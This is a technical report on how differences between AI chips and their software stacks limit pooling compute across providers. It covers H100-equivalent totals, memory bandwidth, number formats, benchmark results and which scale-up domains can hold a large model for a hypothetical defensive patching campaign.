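# Hardware and software differences as a limit on pooling AI compute across providers

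## The chips, their owners and three ways of pooling them

Modern AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, and AMD and Huawei make chips that compete with Nvidia's. Computing capacity, or "compute", limits how large a model a developer can train and how many copies of it can run at the same time, so researchers track the world's total. They usually give it as one number, which they calculate by expressing each chip's specified peak speed as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's (a GPU that began shipping in 2022) and adding up the results. By that count, the world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it has a good deal more now.

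Because the chips differ, such a total may not be usable as a single reserve. Suppose a wave of attacks called for a very large defensive use of AI, such as an emergency campaign to find and patch flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power grids run on. How much of the total could serve that effort?

The usable share is the fraction of nominal compute (the sum of the peak rates) that one effort could turn into useful work if differences in hardware and software were the only obstacle. It excludes several limits that have little to do with the chips themselves: owners would have to consent, most accelerators are already in use, antitrust or export law could forbid some arrangements, and long distances between sites slow traffic between them.

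### Training and inference

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. An H100 can reach 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this rate as its standard of comparison. Epoch AI is a research group that publishes the most detailed public estimates of the world's compute.

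Most of these operations go into multiplying matrices, and Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* why the same multiplication can suit a chip well or badly. In training, the chips run a batch of text through every layer of the model, measure the error in the output, work backwards to find how much each weight (a number that stores part of what the model has learned) contributed to it, and adjust the weights. Thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, pass through the same weights at once. A chip therefore does a great deal of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, and its FLOP/s rating limits its speed.

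Inference is the use of a finished model, and it has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, which uses the hardware much as training does. During decode, it produces its answer one token at a time, and every token requires another pass over the weights. The chip then does orders of magnitude less arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory than it does in prefill, so memory speed becomes the bottleneck. Operators recover some of the lost efficiency by batching, which means decoding for many users at once.

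Training and inference also differ in how many chips have to work in sync. A large training run is one computation spread over thousands of chips that combine their results at every step, so one slow chip holds up the rest. Inference is easy to divide because separate copies of a model exchange nothing while they work, and each copy needs only enough chips to hold the model and answer at a reasonable speed.

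Hunting for software flaws would be mostly inference. A model reads code, proposes a flaw, then writes a test that triggers it and a patch, and it can work on many programs in parallel. Defenders would need to train a model only if they wanted to adapt it to the task first. Most accelerators can do both training and inference. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, and in an emergency the research half could in principle switch to inference. But chipmakers have begun to specialise. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) reports that Google's eighth generation of TPUs is the first to come in different configurations for different work, including real-time reasoning and large-scale training.

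### The software between a model and a chip

A model's weights are numbers in a file that can be copied to any data centre, but the software stack ties the model to a particular kind of chip. At the top of the stack, a developer describes the model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX. A compiler turns that description into a series of operations, each of which runs as a kernel, a small program for one particular chip. A collective communication library lets many chips exchange and sum data. At the bottom, a driver passes the work to the hardware. Several chipmakers often support the same framework, but most of the software below it is specific to one maker.

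Nvidia's software stack, CUDA, dates from 2006. Peake observes that each GPU generation has added new units for AI arithmetic without changing how programmers address the chip, so old code generally still runs on new GPUs, though it may not run fast. The Hopper generation (H100 and H200) introduced the 8-bit format FP8, and the Blackwell generation (B200 and B300) introduced the 4-bit format FP4. Kernels must be rewritten to take advantage of either. Nvidia GPUs exchange data using a library, NCCL, and fast links, NVLink. NVLink joins eight GPUs in a typical H100 server and 72 in a Blackwell rack. Such a group, called a scale-up domain, can act almost as one large chip. Data leaving the group travels over a slower scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet.

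AMD has copied this arrangement closely. Its software stack, ROCm, includes a programming language so similar to CUDA that tools can translate much of the code automatically, and its communication library, RCCL, offers the same function calls as NCCL. These similarities make it easier to move a model between Nvidia and AMD chips, but an AMD GPU still cannot join an exchange that NCCL is running, because each library works only with its own maker's chips.

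TPUs are built around a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data flows in a fixed rhythm, and they leave most of the scheduling to the compiler. Developers usually write in JAX, a Python library from Google, and Google's XLA compiler schedules the whole program before it runs, including communication between chips. Inter-chip links connect each TPU directly to its neighbours, and in the seventh generation, Ironwood, they can join 9,216 chips in one domain. For years this stack served mainly Google's staff and cloud customers, but SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes a new stack for outside users, TorchTPU, and Google's decision to sell Ironwood chips as well as rent them.

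Amazon's Trainium also has systolic arrays. Its software stack, Neuron, compiles PyTorch or JAX models for the chip. Its fast links, NeuronLink, join 16 chips in a standard Trainium2 server and 64 in the larger version. Huawei's Ascend chips use the CANN stack, which sits under Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, or under PyTorch with an adapter. Huawei also supplies its own communication library and links, and its largest current 910C-generation systems connect 384 chips.

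| Chip family | Usual software | Exchange between chips | Fastest links | H100-equivalents delivered by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | PyTorch, CUDA | NCCL | NVLink | over 13 million |
| Google TPU | JAX, XLA | part of XLA | inter-chip links | almost 4 million |
| AMD Instinct | PyTorch, ROCm | RCCL | Infinity Fabric | about 1.2 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | PyTorch or JAX, Neuron | part of Neuron | NeuronLink | about 0.9 million |
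| Huawei Ascend | PyTorch or MindSpore, CANN | HCCL | Huawei's own | about 0.7 million |

The Nvidia and Google figures are Epoch AI's own totals. The AMD and Huawei figures are sums of the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026, except that AMD's last quarter comes from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The Trainium2 figure counts each of 1.4 million chips as about two thirds of an H100.

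Nvidia's 13 million H100-equivalents include several generations of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the company had shipped about 4.3 million Hopper GPUs and 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by late October 2025. The Blackwell GPUs provided more compute in total because each counts for about two and a half H100s. About 900,000 older A100-type GPUs, which do not support FP8 arithmetic, make up less than 300,000 H100-equivalents.

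### Who owns the chips

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that their share was 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's compute, with almost 4 million of them from TPUs. Nvidia chips provided most of the compute at the other four. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. China's share is larger when compute is counted by location instead of owner. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running index of its findings, puts about 10% of the compute delivered since 2022 in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

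The world's compute is less fragmented than the number of chip families implies. About two thirds of it runs CUDA, and a single company owns the largest block that doesn't. Nvidia's chips are spread more widely among owners, as only around half of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from the large cloud companies and Meta.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the chips they use, hardly appear in it. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, under a third of the world total. The rest includes cloud capacity for thousands of other customers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts at Google and Meta. Pooling only what these five leading developers use would therefore leave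 out most of the world's compute, even if all the chips were compatible. A broader effort would involve owners who have many chips but no leading model of their own.

These ownership figures are nearly a year old, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice the compute shipped the previous quarter and half the total TPU stock of nine months earlier. Across all makers, the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Voronoi's figures put the compute added in the last quarter of 2025 at 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If additions kept to the trend, the first three quarters of 2026 brought about 22 million more, for a world total slightly above 40 million. The true figure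 could be lower, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its newest generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

These numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU compute by 36%, and in March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. The totals also cover delivered chips, which can take weeks or months to come online.

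### Three ways of pooling

How much the differences between chips matter depends on what the chips have to do together. "Pooling" can mean anything from dividing a list of tasks among chips to making different chips work as one machine, and these have very different technical demands.

The loosest arrangement is *separate models, one aim*. Each provider runs its own model on its own chips, and the providers divide the work, so their hardware and software need not be compatible. In a patching campaign, Google might run Gemini on TPUs to search one set of software libraries for flaws while OpenAI ran its GPT models on Nvidia GPUs to search another. Every provider needs a model that is good enough for the task and already runs well on its chips. The work has to divide into independent pieces, and the results have to come back in a form that others can check, such as a flaw report with a test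 that reproduces the flaw. An ordinary internet connection is enough to exchange the work and results. A provider whose model misses the harder flaws adds less than the size of its compute suggests, and an owner without a capable model cannot take part.

Under *one model, many fleets*, copies of the same model run independently on different types of chip. A restaurant chain does something similar when it sends one recipe to kitchens with different ovens: the recipe travels easily, and each kitchen then has to adjust times and temperatures until the dish comes out right. This would bring in the owners who have chips and no strong model, and it asks more of the engineering:

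- Some group of chips in each fleet, normally a scale-up domain, must have enough memory for the weights and for the text in progress, and enough speed to make the effort worthwhile.
- Every operation in the model needs a kernel for that chip, and the chip must support the number format of the weights, or engineers must convert them.
- The copies must behave alike, closely enough that a safety or quality test on one chip is good evidence about the others.

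The fleets need a common network only to carry tasks and results. Moving the model is quick, since a trillion weights in an 8-bit format take up about a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can deliver in 80 seconds.

*One computation, mixed chips* is the tightest arrangement, in which different types of chip work together on a single training run or a single copy of a model. All the conditions on memory, kernels and number formats still apply. The chips also need a communication library that works on every type present, which neither NCCL nor RCCL does. They have to represent and round the numbers they exchange in compatible ways, or errors can build up from step to step. The links between them must be fast enough for constant traffic, since in the simplest form of large-scale training the chips exchange an amount of data comparable to the whole model at every step. Someone also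 has to divide the work in proportion to each chip's real speed, or the fast chips will sit idle until the slow ones finish. A milder version exists for inference, where one type of chip handles prefill and passes its intermediate results to another type for decode. This handover happens once per request, so it needs a fast link and a common data layout, but the chips don't have to stay in step throughout.

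A campaign to find and patch flaws could achieve a lot using separate models, and more if its organisers could run the best available model on more fleets. It would need to split one computation across different types of chip only in unusual cases: to train a new model larger than any single type of chip could support, or to serve a model too big for the available chips.

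## How unlike chips are added into one total

A total such as "20 million H100-equivalents" uses one specification of each chip, its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ an H100's peak 8-bit FLOP/s)

Google's Ironwood TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI uses the peak "dense" rate for this comparison. It excludes the doubled rate that Nvidia also advertises for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

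Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it believes the major laboratories now use that format widely for training and inference. It considers operations per second the most useful single measure of a chip, but calls the H100-equivalent "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper".

The proxy works as long as every chip achieves the same utilization as an H100. Utilization is the rate of useful arithmetic a chip achieves on a job divided by its peak rate. Well-optimised jobs usually reach 35–50%, and poorly optimised ones can fall to 10–20%. Differences in utilization between chips distort comparisons, but low utilization alone does not. If H100s and Ironwoods both ran the same job at 40%, a million Ironwoods would still do the work of 2.3 million H100s. If the Ironwoods managed only 30%, they would do the work of about 1.7 million. These differences depend on memory, software and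 the links between chips.

### Memory bandwidth and the roofline rule

A chip can only multiply numbers that have arrived from its memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch per second, and the roofline rule combines this with the peak rate:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 591 operations per byte, the same crossover point that *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of technical notes, gives for this chip. If a job does fewer operations per byte than that, memory bandwidth limits its speed and part of the arithmetic hardware sits idle.

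During decode, operations per byte depend on batch size. With 8-bit weights, each weight is one byte, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. Serving one user therefore takes 2 operations per byte, and serving a batch of 32 users takes 64.

The rule can rank a chip above one with a much higher peak speed. Nvidia's H20 is a version of the H100 that the company slowed down for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, but the H20 kept fast memory.

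| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Attainable rate in decode, 32 users (trillion FLOP/s) | 214 | 256 |
| Attainable rate in prefill, over 1,000 operations per byte (trillion FLOP/s) | 1,979 | 296 |

The H100's peak compute is almost seven times the H20's, yet the H20 is about 20% faster at decode with this batch size. The H100 becomes faster once the batch reaches about 44 users. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips add about 150,000 H100-equivalents to the world total, though for decode in small batches they could match more than a million H100s.

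Real models stay memory-limited at larger batch sizes than this example implies. Many of the largest are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has about 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*. That is about 3%, so a server needs roughly 33 times as many tokens in progress to use each weight as often as in the table. Each conversation also has its own key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far. The chip must reread this cache for every new token, and larger batches do little to reduce the amount it reads per token.

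Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and call software tools along the way, typically have long conversations. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 tokens of output. Most of the input repeats earlier turns. A chip with enough memory can store the results of processing those turns and reuse them, but a chip that has run out must recompute them or fetch them from slower memory.

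The B200 and B300 are Nvidia GPUs with similar 8-bit peaks, but the B300 has 50% more memory. A server of B300s running 384 agent sessions at once found 91% of the earlier text in the GPUs' own memory, while a server of B200s running 196 sessions found 73%. The B300s could hold about 43 million tokens of conversation and the B200s about 22 million, because the model's weights take up the same space on both, leaving all of the B300's extra memory for conversations.

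### Links and software

When a model is spread over several chips, they exchange intermediate results at every layer, so slow links leave them waiting. A larger scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by fast links, also lets operators spread a mixture-of-experts model's experts over more chips and gather enough users to keep each expert busy. The world total barely reflects this, since a B200 counts for nearly the same in an eight-GPU server as in a 72-GPU rack. How much a rack helps depends on the model and the software. On one model that Quilici and colleagues tested, B200s and B300s in ordinary servers delivered more throughput per dollar than the racks. The program that assigns requests to GPUs in the racks can become a bottleneck, and no well-tuned kernels existed for spreading that model over many chips.

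Poor software can keep a capable chip from performing well. AMD's MI355X could serve short, single-turn requests to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, from the day the model came out. But Quilici and colleagues report that the chip's kernels failed on long agent sessions in the first week. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers to calculate the performance the roofline allows and then measure what the model achieves. If the two differ, the software needs more work, such as custom kernels or a different way of splitting the model across chips.

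### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026 with Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It rates chips for inference by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. Its unit is the GB300, the version of Nvidia's B300 that usually comes in 72-GPU racks, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more than raw speed suggests, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

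*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), an earlier Epoch AI paper, models how fast a chip cluster can generate text at a given cost per token. The model combines four limits: arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency (the fixed delay on every exchange). It searches for the fastest arrangement by varying the batch size and how the language model is divided among chips. A chip has no single speed in this framework, because the best arrangement for quick answers differs from the best one for cheap answers.

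Counting memory and links changes how chips rank, including those that tie on peak arithmetic. The H200 and H100 have the same 8-bit peak, and Epoch AI's sales estimates put them in one category. But the H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second, and Mo, writing for the cloud company GMI Cloud, says this lets it read weights and caches 43% faster than the H100. The GB300 also ties with the older GB200 at 8 bits but has more memory. Counting links raises chips in large racks relative to the same chips in small servers.

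The measured growth rate also depends on the index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity of the world's chips for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. If the older chips' capacity did not change, owners added 3.6 units of inference capacity and 1.6 units of compute for every unit of each they had at the start of the year. Each H100-equivalent added that year therefore provided about 2.25 times as much capacity for agentic inference as the average one already installed.

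Faster memory is probably not the main cause of this gain, because a GB200 has slightly less memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent than an H100. The GB200 has 8 terabytes per second and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which gives 3.2 terabytes per second for each, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The gain more likely comes from other changes between Hopper and Blackwell, which added memory for holding long conversations and expanded scale-up domains from the usual eight GPUs to 72.

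Adding up memory bandwidth would not solve the problem either. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Groq's inference chips lack the usual high-bandwidth memory because they keep data in memory built into the chip. They would count as zero in a total of that memory's bandwidth, though they can move data at 150 terabytes per second.

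### How the number format changes the ratio

Epoch AI argues that the choice of 8 bits rarely affects comparisons, because a chip's peak rate usually doubles when each number uses half as many bits. This doubling holds between 16 and 8 bits on most current chips, but fails at 4 bits, which only some chips support.

A B200 can perform 9,000 trillion dense FP4 operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, about twice its 8-bit rate. Hopper GPUs have no FP4 arithmetic, so using numbers shorter than 8 bits does not raise an H100's rate above 1,979 trillion. A GB300's FP4 rate is three times its 8-bit rate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* gives 1,080 quadrillion FP4 operations per second for a rack of 72 GB300s, or 15 quadrillion per GB300, and 720 quadrillion for a rack of 72 GB200s.

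These differences change the totals for whole fleets. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had shipped by late October 2025 included 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. Counted at 8 bits, these come to 6.4 million H100-equivalents, one and a half times the Hopper total. Counting FP4 on the chips that support it raises the figure to about 15 million, three and a half times the Hopper total. Google's specifications for Ironwood list no format below 8 bits, so its TPUs would also count for less relative to Blackwell at 4 bits.

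The larger ratio applies only when arithmetic is the bottleneck. In decode, 4-bit weights help because the chip fetches half as many bytes as with 8-bit weights, and an H100 can get the same benefit by storing weights in 4 bits and expanding them just before multiplying. The two racks in Epoch AI's comparison each have a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second, so the GB300's extra FP4 speed doesn't help a job limited by memory bandwidth. A model can also use 4-bit numbers only if it still works well at that precision.

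### Measured ratios

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by running a model and counting the tokens. The broadest public one is InferenceX, which SemiAnalysis runs on real hardware. Its AgentX test replays the pattern of recorded coding-agent sessions, including pauses and one agent launching several others, so it is the closest public match to a campaign in which agents read and patch code.

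Quilici and colleagues published the first AgentX results in August 2026, mostly as performance per dollar spent owning and running the hardware. AMD's MI355X has an 8-bit peak close to that of Nvidia's B200, so the two should perform about equally when measured in H100-equivalents. The measured ratio between them varied widely with the model and with the serving software, which schedules users' requests on the chips. ATOM is AMD's own serving software, while SGLang and vLLM are open-source programs that run on both makers' chips.

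| Model | Nvidia against AMD's MI355X |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Close: the MI355X on SGLang matched the B200 on vLLM per dollar until 21 August, when new optimisations put the B200 ahead |
| Kimi K3 | With ATOM, the MI355X beat the GB300 rack on vLLM per dollar for part of the range |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times more cost-efficient on SGLang at 150 tokens per second per user; AMD ahead for part of the range with ATOM |
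| Qwen3.5 | Nvidia over 20 times better on SGLang at 90 tokens per second per user |

The AMD hardware was the same throughout, so most of this spread must come from software. Quilici and colleagues say AMD performed poorly on another model, MiniMax M3, because engineers had tuned for short, single-turn requests. They also describe a missing function in AMD's software stack that slowed the transfer of cached conversations between the GPU and the server's main memory. AMD has since added the function. Such gaps can close within months, but an emergency effort would have to start with the software available at the time.

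Differences between generations are also larger than the specifications imply. On Qwen3.5, a B300 using FP4 delivered 12 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and its lead per chip was even larger because a B300 costs more to own. Measured in H100-equivalents, however, a B300 counts as only about two and a half H100s. Part of the gap may be due to less optimisation for the older chip. Quilici and colleagues say this partly explains the poor results on Kimi K3 of Hopper, the H100's generation.

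Results for Google's and Amazon's chips are newer. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that, on agentic performance per dollar, Amazon's Trainium3 beat every accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the rack-scale system of the new Rubin generation. It also reports that TPUs now match or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens in some cases. These findings make it hard to argue that the peak performance of chips outside the CUDA ecosystem is only theoretical. But a cheap chip can deliver more performance per dollar than its rival while doing less work, and in an emergency the owners would already have paid for the chips. A pool's total compute depends on throughput per chip, which InferenceX also publishes.

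According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the benchmark covers Nvidia GPUs from the A100 to Vera Rubin, three AMD chips, Google's Ironwood TPU and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. Trainium3 was added in November. The benchmark omits older TPUs, Huawei's Ascend chips and Amazon's Trainium2. Ascend and Trainium2 together made up about 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

TEAS, a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, has a larger gap in the chips it covers. *TEAS Bench* (2026), the announcement from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, lists Nvidia and AMD GPUs and chips from two smaller makers, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. It doesn't mention TPU, Trainium or Ascend chips, which together made up more than a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

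Results from MLPerf, the industry's long-running benchmark series, depend on which companies choose to enter. Version 6.1 of its inference test, released on 16 September 2026, added an agentic workload (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*). It was the first round to include Vera Rubin, and AMD entered a system of 512 MI355Xs (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*). Entrants tune their own systems, so the results tend to show what a chip can do after expert work. An owner who had to load an unfamiliar model in a hurry would probably get less performance.

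The way operators run a chip can matter more than which chip it is. Nexithon Technologies quotes two results for Vera Rubin from a newer MLPerf test, Endpoints. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or about 32 for each user. With five, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. Total output differed by a factor of 61 on the same type of system. A patching campaign could mostly run with many simultaneous requests, since nobody would be reading the agents' output as it was generated. Each agent would be slower, though. Writing 100,000 tokens in sequence takes about 52 minutes at 32 tokens per second and 10 minutes at 161.

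### Whether the total is too high or too low

For large-scale training and for reading long prompts, the H100-equivalent is a fair way to compare well-supported chips, because arithmetic is usually the main limit. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Nvidia scaled to 10,240 GPUs in MLPerf's latest training round and that Google kept pace. The total still overstates how many operations the chips will perform. At 35–50% utilization, the present stock of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents would deliver the peak output of 14 to 20 million H100s. Most of that loss would remain even if all chips were identical, so it does not count against pooling.

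The total is probably too low for agentic inference, which would make up most of a patching campaign. If Epoch AI's growth figures hold for the present stock, the 40 million H100-equivalents it counts can do as much agentic work as about 70 million H100-equivalents of the average mix of chips installed a year earlier. Most of that extra capacity is in recent chips, especially those in large racks, so Hopper GPUs provide a smaller share of the world's agentic capacity than of its nominal compute.

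The errors are larger for individual fleets. Counting in H100-equivalents can understate the compute of a rack of GB300s severalfold, and it can overstate that of AMD GPUs by a similar factor or more when the model's software is poorly suited to them. Anyone planning a joint effort would need to measure the chosen model on each fleet, at the speed the work requires, before deciding how much work to send to each one.

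## Which chips can hold and run a given model

Chips can't help run a model that doesn't fit in their memory, however fast they are. Few large models fit on a single chip, so usually the scale-up domain as a whole must have enough memory for the weights and for the key-value cache of every conversation in progress.

### Fitting a model with 2 trillion weights

At 8 bits per weight, a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, between DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) in size, would need 2 terabytes (TB) of memory for its weights. An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB), according to SemiAnalysis, so the weights alone would fill 25 of them. Three eight-GPU servers contain only 24, so the model would need a fourth server, which raises total memory to 2.56 TB and leaves 0.56 TB for conversations.

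Tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro by Quilici and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many conversations would fit in memory. A server of B300s has about 0.8 TB more memory than a server of B200s and held about 21 million more tokens, so each token took roughly 40 kilobytes. If the hypothetical model were similar, a conversation of 88,000 tokens (the median request in those tests) would need about 3.5 GB. Four H100 servers could then hold about 160 conversations, or 5 per GPU, and a rack of 72 GB300s about 5,000, or 70 per GPU. Both figures are upper limits because the serving software also needs some memory.

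The table below compares scale-up domains. It uses specifications from Nvidia, Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The 96 GB per Trainium2 chip comes from SemiAnalysis and the 288 GB per B300 from Peake.

| Scale-up domain | Chips | Total memory (TB) | Left after 2 TB of weights (TB) |
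|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 0.64 | does not fit |
| H200 server | 8 | 1.1 | does not fit |
| B200 server | 8 | 1.4 | does not fit |
| Trainium2 server, standard | 16 | 1.5 | does not fit |
| B300 server | 8 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Trainium2 server, larger | 64 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| TPU v6e pod | 256 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| GB200 rack | 72 | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| GB300 rack | 72 | 20 | 18 |
| Trainium3 server, largest | 144 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
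| Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 1,900 | 1,898 |

These figures are for inference. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight because the chips also store the corrections to each weight and running averages of those corrections. Training this model would therefore take 32 TB, more than one GB300 rack can hold. Large training runs already use many racks, so their operators plan for this.

### Why mixture-of-experts models favour large domains

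In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few experts, which are separate blocks of weights. If the hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights used 3% of them per token, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, it would do as much arithmetic per token as a model with 60 billion weights. It would still need memory for all 2 trillion, because the next token may go to different experts.

With many users, nearly every expert receives some tokens at every step. The chips must then read almost all 2 TB from memory to produce one more token for each user. Eight B300s can together read 64 TB per second, so a step takes at least 31 milliseconds and no user gets more than about 32 tokens per second. The 72 GPUs in a GB300 rack can together read 576 TB per second, which reduces the minimum step time to 3.5 milliseconds and raises the limit per user to almost 290 tokens per second.

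Spreading the experts over more chips also creates traffic, since each token must travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In a GB200 rack, every GPU can reach any other in one hop. SemiAnalysis credits this for the rack's strong performance on large mixture-of-experts models, since the experts can occupy dozens of chips without their traffic crossing InfiniBand or Ethernet. AWS describes similar all-to-all links in its 144-chip Trainium3 server and says it optimised them for such models.

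TPU pods are much larger, but their chips are linked differently. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* describes Ironwood's network as a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, made up of blocks of 64 chips. Within a block, a message between two chips takes about three hops on average. An operator would therefore probably run many copies of the model, each on its own block, rather than spread one copy over all 9,216 chips in a pod. Each block has about 13 TB of memory, almost the same as a GB200 rack.

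### Which number formats each generation supports

A model's number format affects how much memory it needs and how fast it runs on a given chip. A chip supports a format in hardware if its multipliers work directly on numbers in that format. FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats, which can represent both very small and very large values. INT8, an older 8-bit format, stores whole numbers.

| Chip | 8-bit arithmetic | FP4 arithmetic |
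|---|---|---|
| A100 | INT8 only | no |
| H100, H200 | FP8 and INT8 | no |
| B200, GB200 | FP8 and INT8 | yes, at twice the FP8 rate |
| B300, GB300 | FP8, with very slow INT8 | yes, at three times the FP8 rate |
| Rubin | FP8 | yes |
| TPU v5p, v6e | INT8; FP8 no faster than 16-bit | no |
| TPU Ironwood | FP8 | no |
| Trainium2 | FP8 | no |
| Trainium3 | FP8 | yes, at the FP8 rate |

When a chip's hardware doesn't support the format of a model's weights, engineers can convert the weights to a wider format in advance. FP4 weights roughly double in size when stored as FP8, so the model may no longer fit in the chip's memory. Engineers can instead keep the weights compressed in memory and expand them just before multiplying, as an H100 can do with 4-bit weights. The multiplication then runs at the rate of the wider format, and expanding the weights takes extra work. An A100 can run an FP8 model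 this way at its 16-bit rate, which is half its INT8 rate.

OpenAI stored most of the 117 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, in a 4-bit format so that the model would fit on one 80 GB GPU. This works even on the H100, which has no FP4 arithmetic. At 16 bits, all the weights would take up 234 GB and need three H100s.

A newer chip can also be much slower than its predecessor in a given format. Nvidia lists 720 quadrillion INT8 operations per second for a GB200 rack but only 24 quadrillion for a GB300 rack, so an owner with an INT8 model would need to convert it to FP8 before moving it to the newer rack. FP4 also has variants. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one scale factor for each block of 16 numbers, while MXFP4 uses one for each block of 32. Blackwell GPUs support both, but Trainium3 supports only MXFP4 of the two, so NVFP4 weights must be rounded again before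 Trainium3 can use them in 4-bit arithmetic.

Number formats also affect the world total of AI compute. Epoch AI counts each TPU v6e as 0.93 H100s, which matches the chip's INT8 rate. Google lists its FP8 rate as 918 trillion operations per second, half the INT8 rate. TPU v5p has the same mismatch. These two chips account for about 2.4 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales table, but they would do the work of only 1.2 million on an FP8 model limited by arithmetic speed, unless engineers converted the model to INT8.

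### Getting a large model onto smaller or older chips

Owners whose chips are too small for a model can compress it, spread it across servers over the slower scale-out network, or use a smaller model.

At 4 bits, the hypothetical model's weights shrink from 2 TB to about 1.1 TB, including the scale factors. Two H100 servers could then hold the model, but with room for only about 50 conversations. Compression helps more if the owner keeps all four servers, because the space for conversations grows from 0.56 TB to about 1.46 TB, enough for about 420 conversations instead of 160.

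Compressing a model loses some quality. The loss is usually very small at 8 bits and can be larger at 4, particularly if the developer did not train the model for that format. Agents may be more sensitive to this than ordinary benchmarks suggest, because small errors add up over a long task. If a task had 100 steps and any error spoiled it, lowering the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.8% would cut the share of completed tasks from 90% to 82%. These rates are only illustrative, so organisers would have to test the compressed model on real flaws before relying on it.

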